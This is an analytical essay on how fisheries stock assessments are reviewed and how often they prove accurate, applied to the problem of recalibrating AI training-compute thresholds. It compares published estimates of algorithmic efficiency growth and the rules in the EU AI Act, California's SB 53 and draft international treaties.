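Managers adopted neither version of the cod advice for 2026. The agreed record, published in the Scottish Government's *European Union, Norway and the United Kingdom*, sets a quota of 14,034 tonnes, 14% above ICES's second version. The negotiators accepted zero as the headline advice for Southern cod but used the catches at FMSY for the other two substocks. They also agreed on new and larger seasonal closures, and limited catches in the central and southern North Sea to 250 tonnes for UK vessels and 1,500 tonnes for EU vessels. These limits are low for a large area, but they still allow fishing where Southern cod live.

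The fleets are likely to exceed even this quota. Havforskningsinstituttet expects a 2026 catch of 21,131 tonnes, about 50% more than managers allowed. Even without the 3,791 tonnes of discards in that figure, the catch would be 24% over the quota. If catches continue at this level, improving the model further would do little for the cod. The advice would also become harder to judge, because nobody can observe how the stock would have responded to a catch of zero.

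Twenty-nine scientists wrote to the UK government during the autumn 2026 negotiations, urging it to set catch limits in line with the advice (Cahill, 2026, *Scientists again advise zero cod catch in UK waters*). The problem goes beyond cod. The government's own fisheries laboratory found that most of the limits the UK had negotiated for 2026 did not follow scientific advice (Speare-Cole, *Conservationists call for end to overfishing as experts issue zero-catch advice*).

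The difficulty with mackerel is sharing the catch. Countries may agree on the total ICES advises, then set national quotas that add up to more. According to Marine Stewardship Council figures reported in Fishnews' *ИКЕС повысил рекомендации по скумбрии, путассу и сельди*, catches of mackerel, blue whiting and Norwegian spring-spawning herring exceeded the advice by about 7.5 million tonnes in total over the past decade. The council, which certifies sustainable fisheries, no longer certifies any fishery for these stocks in the northeast Atlantic.

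The North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission, which regulates fishing in the region's international waters, has adopted the advised total mackerel catch of 352,938 tonnes for 2027. The measure passed by majority vote, with Russia against, and the commission's herring measure sets a total catch without dividing it among countries, according to Fishnews' *НЕАФК дала рекомендации по промыслу на 2027 год*.

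## Do reviewed assessments turn out to be accurate?

Reviewers had approved the mackerel and cod models before doubts arose, but two cases can't show how often an approved assessment is badly wrong. It is fairly easy to check whether later assessments of the same stock agree with an approved one, but much harder to establish whether it was close to the true number of fish. Even if it was, the review may not be the reason, since the analysts' first draft could have been just as accurate.

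### How far successive assessments differ

Ralston, Punt and colleagues (2011), in *A meta-analytic approach to quantifying scientific uncertainty in stock assessments*, collected 81 assessments of 17 well-studied stocks on the US West Coast. They left out updates, which the rules prevent from differing much from the assessment before. For each stock, they compared the biomass that different assessments estimated for the same year, over the most recent 20 years, and measured the spread as

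σ² = Σ (ln B − mean of ln B)² / Σ (n − 1)

Here B is one assessment's estimate for a given year, and the mean covers all n assessments that include that year. If one assessment puts the stock at 40,000 tonnes in 2005 and another puts it at 60,000, σ is 0.29.

Across all 17 stocks, σ was 0.36, a spread of about 37% around the mean. If the errors follow a normal curve on the logarithmic scale, two assessments of the same stock will differ by more than 40% about half the time. The models' own margins of error averaged only 18%.

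The gap was widest for shortspine thornyhead, a deep-water fish. Its latest model had a margin of error of 9%, among the smallest, but its three assessments had by far the largest spread (σ = 0.92). Most of the change came in 2005, when new information indicated that larger fish are less likely to be caught. The earlier models' margins of error did not allow for this change.

More data did not necessarily make estimates more consistent. Pacific hake is one of the best-studied stocks on that coast, yet estimates of its 1985 spawning stock ranged from 1.2 to 5.9 million tonnes across 15 assessments in 18 years.

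Ralston and colleagues list new data, different model structures, new software, and changes of analyst or reviewer among the causes of the spread. The review process itself may therefore contribute to it, although they did not estimate how much.

They considered 0.36 a lower bound. Repeat assessments use much of the same data, so an error common to all of them does not show up as a difference between them. The calculation also leaves out errors in the forecast and in FMSY. *Estimating among assessment variation in overfishing limits* (2019) describes a more direct measure that compares the overfishing limits projected from successive assessments instead of their biomass estimates.

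### From past differences to a safety margin

The Pacific council used this spread to set σ in its formula for the acceptable biological catch (ABC). Its scientific committee chooses σ, and the council decides how much risk of overfishing to accept. The committee agreed that uncertainty could not be lower for stocks with less data. It had no comparable set of assessments for those stocks, so it doubled σ to 0.72 for stocks with moderate data and quadrupled it to 1.44 for those with little. The default σ for the council's best-studied stocks has since risen to 0.5 (Satterthwaite 2023, *The reproducibility crisis meets stock assessment science*).

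Suppose an assessment gives an overfishing limit of 10,000 tonnes. With an accepted 45% chance of overfishing and a σ of 0.36, the ABC is 10,000 × exp(−0.126 × 0.36), or about 9,560 tonnes. The table shows results for other values.

| Invented example: basis for σ | σ | ABC at a 45% chance | ABC at a 40% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The models' own average margin of error | 0.18 | 9,780 t | 9,550 t |
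| Spread among past assessments | 0.36 | 9,560 t | 9,130 t |
| Current default for the best-studied stocks | 0.50 | 9,390 t | 8,810 t |
| Original value for stocks with little data | 1.44 | 8,340 t | 6,940 t |

The margin in the example is only 4% because the council accepts nearly even odds of overfishing. A margin this small does little to protect against large errors. With σ at 0.36 and a limit of 9,560 tonnes, there is still a 23% chance that the limit is at least a quarter too high.

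Setting a margin this way has an advantage over asking each panel how uncertain it feels, because it uses what happened to earlier estimates. But the formula assumes that assessments are as likely to be too low as too high. If they are usually too high, the real chance of overfishing will be greater than the council chose.

### New England's optimistic forecasts

The errors for New England's groundfish, which include cod, haddock and several flatfish, were mostly in the same direction. Brooks and Legault (2016), in *Retrospective forecasting*, tested the projections for 12 of these stocks, examining each input for sources of bias and trying ways to reduce it. A projection starts from the latest estimate of the stock, so if that estimate is too high, the catch advice is likely to be too high, even if the rest of the forecast is right.

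Wiedenmann and Jensen, in *Uncertainty in Stock Assessments Impacts Harvest Rates*, compared the targets since 2004 with later estimates. On average, the fleet caught 29% less than the target catch, but its harvest rate was 151% above the target rate. Overestimated abundance was the largest of several causes of the high harvest rate.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Managers want the fleet to catch 20% of a stock that they forecast at 10,000 tonnes, so they set a target of 2,000 tonnes. The fleet catches 1,420 tonnes, which is 29% less. If later assessments show that this catch was 50% of the stock, two and a half times the intended share, then the stock was only about 2,800 tonnes and the forecast was about three and a half times the actual size. The real averages can't be combined this precisely, because a few extreme stocks may have raised the average harvest rate, but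 they imply that forecasts were far too high for many stocks.

In a follow-up paper, *Could recent overfishing of New England groundfish have been prevented?*, Wiedenmann and Jensen (2019) studied stocks whose recent catch targets had been above the level that defines overfishing. They found that in many cases, catching the full original target would have made the stock collapse. A margin of 4% or 9% would have made little difference to errors of this size.

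Wiedenmann and Jensen (2018) describe an older and more serious case in Canada, where analysts repeatedly overestimated northern cod before the collapse of the early 1990s. They used the fleet's catch rates as an index of abundance, but those rates rose while the stock was shrinking. High catch limits and an oversized fleet then contributed to the collapse.

### Tests on stocks whose size is known

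All these comparisons use a later assessment in place of the truth. Deroba, Butterworth and colleagues (2015) avoided this in *Simulation testing the robustness of stock assessment models to error* by giving assessment modellers artificial data to fit models to. In a self-test, the analyst fits the same model that produced the data, to see whether it can recover the answer when its assumptions are true. In a cross-test, the analyst fits a different model, which is closer to real assessments, where nobody knows the right assumptions.

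The models often agreed on the trend in biomass but not on the absolute amount of fish. Models of similar types, such as those that track fish by age, tended to give similar results. Estimates for the most recent years were the least robust.

These weaknesses matter for setting a catch limit in tonnes, which requires an estimate of the current amount of fish and not just the trend since 1980. The result for similar models also matters for review, because a panel may take agreement between two age-structured models as independent confirmation when it reflects their common design. A panel would learn more from fitting a different type of model, even one it trusts less.

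The experiment by Deroba and colleagues tested how well models recover a known answer, but it didn't include review panels. Simulations also can't show how large the errors are in real assessments, because that depends on how far the real stock departs from the model's assumptions.

### Do assessments overstate depleted stocks?

Edgar, Bates and colleagues (2024) made the broadest comparison of real assessments in *Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries*, published in *Science*. They collected 986 assessments of 230 stocks. Whenever an older assessment gave a biomass for its final year, they compared it with the estimate for that same year in the stock's most recent assessment, which gave 756 comparisons. They expressed each biomass as a share of the largest biomass in the stock's history, because most assessments in their database did not report an unfished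 biomass.

On average, the older assessments put this share 11.5% higher than the latest ones did. The older estimates were too high for 152 stocks and too low for 77. In 8.5% of assessments, the older figure was more than double the later one.

The direction of the error depended on the state of the stock. After 14 years of hindsight, estimates had fallen by half for collapsed stocks (those below 10% of their maximum) and risen by 23% for stocks in the best condition. Bias was greater where the sea was warming quickly and smaller where the assessment used a long series of data. Edgar and colleagues found no sign that newer assessments were less biased than older ones.

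Overfished stocks had "phantom recoveries". An older assessment would show the stock growing in the last two years it covered, but the latest assessment would not show that growth. As a result, managers could wrongly think that the stock was larger than it was and that their current rules were working.

Edgar and colleagues then assumed that the latest assessments would turn out, ten years from now, to have the same biases. Correcting for those biases raised the number of collapsed stocks from 13 to 24, which is why they claim in their summary that 85% more stocks have probably collapsed than managers recognise. That claim is a forecast about eleven stocks, and it depends on past errors repeating.

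### The replies, and what remains of the finding

*Taking stock of global fisheries* (Froese and Pauly, 2024), a perspective published alongside the study, supported its conclusion that current models overestimate how productive stocks are and how fast they recover. *Bias in Fisheries Models Could Be Driving Overfishing* (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2025) also took the result seriously, though Pew had given fellowships to two of the study's authors.

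Other fisheries scientists disputed the study in the press. Steven Cadrin, who later led the ICES team on Northern Shelf cod, called the findings "invalid", partly because the latest assessments may be just as prone to error as the older ones (Saving Seafood, 2024). Ray Hilborn of the University of Washington replied that many managers already look back at past estimates and correct for bias, so many of the study's recommendations are in place. He also thought the larger problem was that about half of the world's fish stocks have no assessment.

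Cadrin is right that a later assessment can also be wrong. But if old and new assessments were equally wrong and their errors were random, about half the revisions would go up and half down. A split of 152 to 77 would be very unlikely, even allowing for the methods that stocks in one region often share. Either the first estimates tend to be too high or the later ones tend to be too low. The first explanation is more plausible, because the later assessment has several more years of catches and surveys of the same year classes. The later assessment could still be wrong about natural mortality (M), in which case both estimates would be wrong.

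The difference between depleted and healthy stocks is less certain. Edgar and colleagues used the latest assessment both to decide which stocks were overfished and to measure the error in the older assessments. This can create an apparent bias even if, for example, every stock is really at 40% of its maximum and both old and new assessments have unbiased random errors with a σ of 0.36.

| Invented example | Latest estimate below 40% | Latest estimate above 40% |
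|---|---|---|
| True share of maximum biomass | 40% | 40% |
| Typical older estimate | 40% | 40% |
| Typical latest estimate | 30% | 53% |
| Apparent error in the older estimate | 33% too high | 25% too low |

In the table, the older assessments seem to overestimate depleted stocks and underestimate healthy ones, though they did neither. Real stocks differ much more in their true condition, so the effect should be smaller for them. Edgar and colleagues also classified the stocks by their condition five years earlier, and the results changed little. This is only partly reassuring, because an error in an assessment usually affects neighbouring years too.

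Sorting the stocks cannot explain the average overestimate of 11.5%, because that figure includes all of them. It also cannot explain why fishing in New England so often exceeded the target rate. The evidence for some upward bias is therefore fairly good, at least among the well-documented stocks in the study. The claim that estimates for collapsed stocks are typically double the true value needs more support. So does the count of 24 collapsed stocks, which relies on the same corrections.

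### Did the review make them better?

None of these studies compares assessments before and after a benchmark, or reviewed assessments with unreviewed ones. Ralston and colleagues studied a region where review is routine and had no unreviewed group. Edgar and colleagues tested seven possible influences on bias, including the stock's commercial value, but not the type of review. Commercial value is at best a rough proxy for review, since valuable stocks tend to get both more data and more scrutiny. Biomass estimates for overfished stocks were less biased when the stock was valuable, but for collapsed stocks, bias in the estimated share of the stock remaining increased with value.

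*Evaluation of the Pacific Fishery Management Council Stock Assessment Review Process* (Remington, Kilarski and colleagues, 2026), the most recent evaluation of a review system, concluded that the West Coast process provides high-quality scientific review. It drew on documents, observation of meetings, and interviews and focus groups with nearly 40 participants. One of its criteria was accuracy, defined as whether people perceive the information as accurate. It did not compare the panels' biomass estimates with later ones, so it doesn't show whether reviewed assessments turn out to be accurate. The contractor had to issue a revised version after finding five inaccurate or non-existent references, which it blamed on an AI tool and inadequate checking.

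Agreement between successive assessments doesn't show that they are accurate either. Suppose M is really 0.2 but a panel approves 0.4, the higher value in the first section's invented example. If no better evidence appears, even the next benchmark may keep 0.4, and the biomass estimates could agree closely for twenty years while being far too high.

If accuracy is measured by agreement between successive assessments, a good correction can count as an error. For example, if the next panel corrects M to 0.2, the biomass estimate will fall sharply, and that fall will count as a large error. An agency could get the best score for consistency by never changing its assumptions. The large rise in the mackerel estimate after the 2025 benchmark therefore doesn't show whether the benchmark made the assessment better or worse.

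Review could even introduce bias. Satterthwaite (2023) argues that reviewers and managers may examine a pessimistic assessment more closely than an optimistic one. When scientists on the Pacific council's committee raised this concern in 2021, a council member replied that extra attention to pessimistic results was logical, because managers and fishermen need to be confident in them. When a simpler type of assessment first came before the council, someone suggested accepting its results if the stock looked healthy but not using them to declare a stock overfished.

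Satterthwaite simulated a system whose first assessments had no overall bias, and found that selectively repeating some of them was enough to raise the catch advice. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose σ is 0.5, the council accepts a 45% chance of overfishing, and it orders new assessments for the 10% of stocks whose estimates are furthest below the truth. The new estimates will usually be closer to the truth. But 45% of them will lead to limits that are too high, whereas none of the originals did. This raises the share of all limits that are too high from 45% to 49.5%, which removes nearly all of the safety margin.

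This assumes that the new assessment's errors are independent of the old one's, which is unlikely when both use the same data. Satterthwaite thought that plausible amounts of selective scrutiny would not fundamentally undermine the advice, but could cause a bias about as large as the difference between commonly used safety margins. The simulation shows the effect of uneven scrutiny but doesn't measure how often panels apply it. A simple precaution would be to re-examine unusually high estimates as often as unusually low ones. Edgar and colleagues instead propose an independent "red team" assessment that encourages pessimistic scenarios. This might counter existing optimism, but it could introduce a pessimistic bias if the original assessment was sound.

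Agencies already have some of the material for a direct test of whether review improves accuracy. According to Satterthwaite, the model that a panel endorses differs from the analysts' initial proposal in the vast majority of cases. Researchers could test which version better predicts surveys from the following five years. Comparing both versions with the next assessment would not be enough, because that assessment will probably inherit the approved version's assumptions. Survey predictions would still be a poor test of the natural mortality rate (M).

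A stronger test would extend the simulation by Deroba and colleagues to include review panels. Analysts would assess an invented stock, reviewers would examine the draft and ask for changes, and the organisers would compare both the draft and the approved version with the true biomass. The organisers would need to repeat this with many stocks and several panels, but reviewers are already scarce. They would also need to give each stock a realistic biology and fishing history so that reviewers could use their knowledge of species and fleets.

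## Which estimates would be reviewed to recalibrate a compute threshold?

A compute threshold goes out of date as algorithms improve, much as a catch limit does when the fish stock changes. Thresholds are set in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used in training. With better model designs, training methods and data, a model just under the threshold in 2028 will be more capable than one just under it in 2026.

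Algorithmic efficiency describes how little computation a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. If the amount needed falls by a factor of g each year, a threshold has to fall equally fast to stay at the same level of capability:

threshold after t years = starting threshold ÷ g^t

Suppose a cap is set at 10^25 FLOP and efficiency triples each year (g = 3). After two years, a developer who uses the full 10^25 FLOP gets results that would have taken 9 × 10^25 FLOP with the first year's methods. The larger figure is the developer's effective compute, which is the actual computation multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a base year. To restore the cap's original strength, the regulator would have to lower it to 10^25 ÷ 9, or about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. If g changes over time, the regulator divides by each year's value in turn.

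Forecasters also use g, the factor by which algorithms improve each year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies yearly growth factors of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for spending and 3 for algorithms, and rounds the result down to tenfold yearly growth in effective compute. If g were 6 instead of 3, the product would be 22.5.

### Estimating the rate from published models

AI models improve partly because developers use more computation and partly because their methods get better. Both changes have happened together, so the record shows the total improvement much more clearly than the share from better methods. The same problem arose with the invented fishery in the first section, where the survey showed total deaths but not how many fishing had caused.

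Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, tried to separate the two with a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's performance from its size and training data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model), D is the amount of training text, E is the loss that no model can avoid, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues multiplied N and D by factors that grow exponentially with time, so a newer model is treated as if it had more parameters and training text than it does. Training computation is about 6 × N × D, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of effective size and effective data. In an invented example, if effective size doubles every 24 months and effective data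 every 12, effective compute doubles every 8 months, because 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8.

Fitted to about 231 models from 2012 to 2023, the equation gives a halving time of 8.4 months for the computation needed to reach a given performance, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This makes g about 2.7, usually rounded to 3, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. The figure covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and not later improvements such as fine-tuning. It is now mainly of historical interest, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives a range of 2 to 6, citing a 2024 study.

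The interval was probably too narrow. Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of their equation, and versions with changing exponents α and β predicted the held-out data nearly as well as the one they chose. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 review from a research institute that tracks AI trends, gives an interval of 1.5 to 64 for the same estimate with updated data. It also describes Parker Whitfill's objection that the equation wrongly treats all developers as equally efficient at any given date. Correcting this could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower.

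In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) allowed for differences between developers. They used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, all scored on the same test suite. Progress shared by the whole field was a factor of 7.5 between the first and last parts of that period, or roughly a factor of 3 to 4 a year. On a mathematics suite, the factor was 11.

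The differences between developers were much larger than a year's shared progress. Some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as small developers, and efficiency often varied by a factor of 40 even among models from the same company. If a regulator lowered the cap to 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP based on average progress, a developer ten times as efficient as the average could still use only 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP to reach the capability the cap was meant to prevent.

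### Linking test suites

A single test suite covers only a few years, because early models score close to zero and later ones close to 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 suites to get a longer record. They gave each model a capability C and each suite a difficulty D and a slope α, then found the values that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models:

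score = σ(α(C − D))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 100%, so a model scores 50% when its capability equals the suite's difficulty. Two models that never took the same test can be compared through other models that took both tests.

To estimate efficiency from capability, they assumed that capability is C = k · ln(FLOP) + b, where k describes how much capability a developer gains from more computation and b describes the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, efficiency grows by a factor of g = exp(Δb/k). Their central values, Δb = 0.297 and k = 0.168, give a g of about 6.

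The result depends heavily on k, much as the fishing rate in the invented fishery depended on natural mortality. Ho and colleagues could estimate k only from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models in each. The estimate of g was 5 for the first family, 4 for the second and 20 for LLaMA 3.1. They doubted the last figure but had no strong reason to drop it. The study's often-quoted range of 1 to 50 runs from the lowest to the highest limit of the three families' separate intervals, so it is not a single 95% interval. When they followed the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, g rose to about 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

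In simulations, the method of linking scores detected a sudden doubling in the pace of capability gains within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the cases with no acceleration. A regulator could treat an alarm as a reason to look at g again, but not as a reason to change the threshold automatically.

### Catching up with an existing model

The highest estimates come from a simpler method. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates how quickly the least computation needed to match an existing model has fallen. It uses capability scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis and computation estimates from Epoch AI. For each level of capability, MIRI plotted every model that reached the level with less computation than any before it, then fitted a line. The median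 slope for models from 2023 to 2025 gives a g of 16, and a weighted average gives about 60. Taking other studies into account as well, MIRI expects g to be 20, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

The slopes ranged from about 2 a year to about 30,000. In the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the highest slope comes from xAI's Grok 3, the first model in the data to reach its level of capability, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which matched it about a week later with far less estimated computation. The slope was so steep because Grok 3 had used a lot of computation for its capability, not because algorithms had improved that much in a week. Without Grok 3 and another large model, the weighted average falls to 44 but the median stays at 16, so the median is more reliable.

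A comparison of two models from the Chinese developer Qwen also suggests fast progress. The newer model, released seven and a half months after the older one, outperformed it with about a tenth of the computation, equivalent to a roughly 40-fold reduction per year. However, developers may have tuned newer models to the tests, and many newer models reason at length before they answer, which replaces some training computation with computation at the time of use.

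MIRI made a prediction that others can check. A model that scored 65.9 in September 2025 took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. MIRI predicted that by 29 September 2026, the least compute used to train a model with a score of 65 would be around 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, with an 80% interval of 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24. A fair check would use the same version of the index, because a change in its tests would alter the scores, just as a new survey vessel can change the catch of fish when the stock hasn't changed.

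### Rerunning old and new methods

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by training models themselves, using old and new methods with the same amount of computation. Hernandez and Brown did this in 2020 with 15 image-recognition models. They found that the computation needed to match a well-known model from 2012 had fallen 44-fold, with effective compute doubling every 16 months. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, the measured saving depends on the performance level the researchers choose. The saving appears small at an easy level, which an old method can reach with a little more computation, and huge at a hard level, where the old method may need an enormous amount.

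Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues examined this for language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They measured the gain as a function f(C) of the computation C, where a new method using C/f(C) FLOP matches an old one using C FLOP. If f is the same at every scale, a single g is enough. For most of the changes they tested, f was nearly the same at every scale, but the gains were small. Multiplying the separate gains gave a factor of 21.7, while a model with all the changes together was only 7.9 times as efficient.

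The gain from replacing the LSTM, an older type of network, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, grew with scale. The gain was 7.9 at a modest level of performance and 29 at a more demanding one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for 2023 models.

| Change, 2012–2023 | Estimated gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to early transformers | 352 times |
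| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 times |
| Changes whose effect does not depend on scale | 2.6 times |
| All together | About 3,360 times |

This works out at 2.1 a year. At 10^16 FLOP the total gain might have been only 20, or about 1.3 a year. A regulator with a cap of 10^25 FLOP can't estimate g from small experiments, because the gain near the cap may be much larger.

The base year also matters, because recalibration should compare new methods with those in use when the regulator set the threshold. Developers of leading language models had moved to transformers before the European Union adopted its threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 2024, so that change can't have loosened the threshold since. Gundlach and colleagues found that efficiency grew by about 63% a year when they compared a series of ever larger modern models with the LSTM, but the gain stayed at a factor of 2 when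 they compared the same series with an ordinary transformer.

Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs in the experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the extrapolation covers at least five orders of magnitude. The total has also changed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites 6,930 from this research, about twice the current figure. But spread over eleven years, the higher total raises the yearly rate only from 2.1 to 2.2.

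Gundlach and colleagues also did not test different training data, which may matter more than model design. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested different combinations of model designs and data sets from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data contributed more than better designs, although they call it naive to conclude that the work on designs was unimportant. A review of g that considered only published algorithms could miss much of the progress.

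A compute cap could itself change the rate of efficiency gains. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that past gains may have favoured large training runs because developers were scaling up and looked for methods that worked at scale. Under a lasting cap, they would have more reason to improve small runs, so estimates from before the cap could be too low afterwards.

### What each estimate would do to a cap

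The table applies the main estimates to the hypothetical cap of 10^25 FLOP. The last column uses the central value of g.

| Estimate | What it measures | g | Range | Cap after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Reruns, extrapolated to 2023 scale | 2.1 | – | 2.3 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.8–6.3 (95%) | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Most capable models, linked test suites | 6 | 1–50 (three model families) | 2.8 × 10^23 |
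| Epoch AI | One researcher's overall judgment | 10 | 2–50 (80%) | 1.0 × 10^23 |
| MIRI, median | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16 | – | 3.9 × 10^22 |
| MIRI, weighted average | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 60 | – | 2.8 × 10^21 |

The highest cap is about 800 times the lowest. The uncertainty within a single estimate can produce a similarly wide range, because the formula squares any error in g after two years. Epoch AI's range of 2 to 50 for g gives caps from 2.5 × 10^24 down to 4 × 10^21.

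Some of these studies share researchers or data, so they confirm one another less than independent studies would. Epoch AI researchers worked on both studies by Ho and colleagues, and MIRI used Epoch's computation figures. If those figures are wrong for a few important models, several estimates could be wrong in the same direction. Two of the organizations involved also have an interest in the results. Google DeepMind, whose models a threshold would cover, funded the 2025 study, and MIRI campaigns for international limits on AI development, which a high g would help it argue for.

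### Which rate does a threshold need?

MIRI distinguishes the catch-up rate from the rate of progress at the frontier, meaning how fast better methods would improve the best models if computation stayed fixed. Catching up can be faster because later developers can train their models on the output of a more capable one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the capabilities of the model it was distilled from, with about 3% of the computation.

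The right rate therefore depends on what the threshold is for. If a cap is meant to stop anyone from building a model more capable than today's best, the frontier rate is the better guide, because developers have no such model to learn from. If the rule is meant to cover imitators of more capable models already in use, the regulator needs the catch-up rate.

Some estimates measure something other than the cost of training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that better algorithms cut the price of using a model with a given test score by a factor of 3.2 a year, after allowing for cheaper hardware. Because this figure concerns the cost of running a model, it is not direct evidence for a g of 3, although the numbers are close. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, warns against treating similar figures like these as independent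 confirmation.

The regulator and the researchers must also count computation in the same way. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, part of the explanatory text of the EU's AI Act, includes computation used for pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. MIRI's data generally cover only pre-training. If a developer reduces pre-training computation by generating more synthetic data, MIRI's method records the whole reduction as progress, while the EU's count would offset part of it by adding the computation used to generate the data.

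### Who can change a threshold now

The European Commission can change the threshold in the EU's AI Act by delegated act, a measure that it adopts itself but that the European Parliament or the Council can block. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, an official online copy of the text, says that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities". Such a model counts as posing systemic risk, so its developer has extra obligations, but the model is not prohibited. The Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, including algorithmic improvements.

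Article 51 prescribes no method for estimating those improvements and no outside review of the estimate. Recital 111 says the AI Office, the Commission's AI department, should engage with scientists, industry, civil society and other experts. A conversation with experts would satisfy that wording, even if none of them had seen the data or the calculations. Under Article 51, the Act's scientific panel can alert the Commission to a particular model below the threshold that may be as capable as those above it. In the original text of Article 52, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, developers can also argue that their own model poses no systemic risk. Both procedures can correct the treatment of one model without changing the threshold.

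The threshold was still 10^25 in the version of 27 July 2026, which includes that year's amendments to the Act. A better estimate of g would not be enough to update it, because the Act doesn't clearly require a fixed level of capability. Recital 111 defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the most advanced models, and those models keep improving. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. A threshold that kept pace with them would rise from 10^25 to 2.5 × 10^26 in two years, while the formula with g = 3 would lower it to 1.1 × 10^24. The Commission would have to decide which approach the Act requires before reviewers could judge whether an estimate was suitable.

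California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, sets a higher threshold of 10^26 operations. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, including that of a frontier model, but the legislature would have to make any change. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The law lists factors for the department to consider, such as international standards and the views of academics and developers, but it does not prescribe a method for estimating algorithmic progress or require an independent review of the estimate.

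Some draft treaties would prohibit training above a cap and allow an international body to lower it. *The Closing Window* (2026) explains that this power is needed because the cap must come down once developers can train a catastrophically dangerous model below it. The paper cites estimates of g from 3 to 60. By choosing among these estimates, the body could justify lowering the cap over two years to anywhere from 1.1 × 10^24 to 2.8 × 10^21, and governments would have a reason to prefer whichever study supported the cap they wanted.

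Recalibration also can't continue indefinitely. A chip that performs 10^14 operations a second could perform 10^21 FLOP in about four months. The formula would lower a cap of 10^25 FLOP to that level in about eight years if g is 3, or just over three years if g is 16. By then, inspectors would have to watch single machines as well as large data centres. *The Closing Window* predicts that limits on computation would at some point become unworkable.

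## How could a benchmark review certify those estimates?

As long as a cap on training compute remains workable, a regulator has to choose the value of g used to lower it. Researchers have suggested how often to revisit such thresholds, and sometimes who should do it, but have given little attention to how to check the estimate behind a change.

### Published proposals

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recommends that regulators review their thresholds at least once a year. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes that governments meet in Geneva at least that often to review a ban on systems trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. They would also negotiate to create an agency that could adjust this limit. The draft treaty includes no method for estimating algorithmic progress.

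*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes regularly convening an expert panel to revise the limit. The paper acknowledges that this leaves open how the panel would choose the new limit. It suggests scoring models on a broad range of tasks and adjusting the threshold when a model reaches a given score with less computation than before. Because such scores are imprecise, it also suggests adding a substantial safety margin.

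*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, has the most detailed rules for changing the thresholds. A technical body would propose changes, and its director-general could impose an urgent change at once. The urgent change would lapse after thirty days unless an Executive Council approved it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, and either country could veto the change.

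*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, proposes regular reviews of the EU's threshold and continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups. According to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026), the Commission had not committed to an update by April 2026, although experts and EU governments had urged one.

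*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) argues that AI policy has no established process for forming scientific consensus, and proposes that NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, develop one based on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) borrows from emissions trading, but cautions that computation is not itself a harm. A web search found no published proposal to borrow from fisheries. The procedure below is therefore new and based on the rules of ICES and SEDAR, except where it uses part of a named proposal.

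### Fixing the question

Suppose governments agree in January 2028 to ban training above 10^25 FLOP, but ratification delays the treaty's entry into force until January 2030. By then the cap is weaker than they intended. Scher and colleagues expect their own threshold of 10^24 FLOP to weaken in the same way before any agreement takes effect.

Under the terms of reference, reviewers might estimate how much less computation the most efficient developer needed by January 2030 to match a model trained with 10^25 FLOP using the best methods of January 2028. They would use the most efficient developer because a cap based on an average would be too loose for that developer. The terms also have to list which computation counts, including any used to generate synthetic data.

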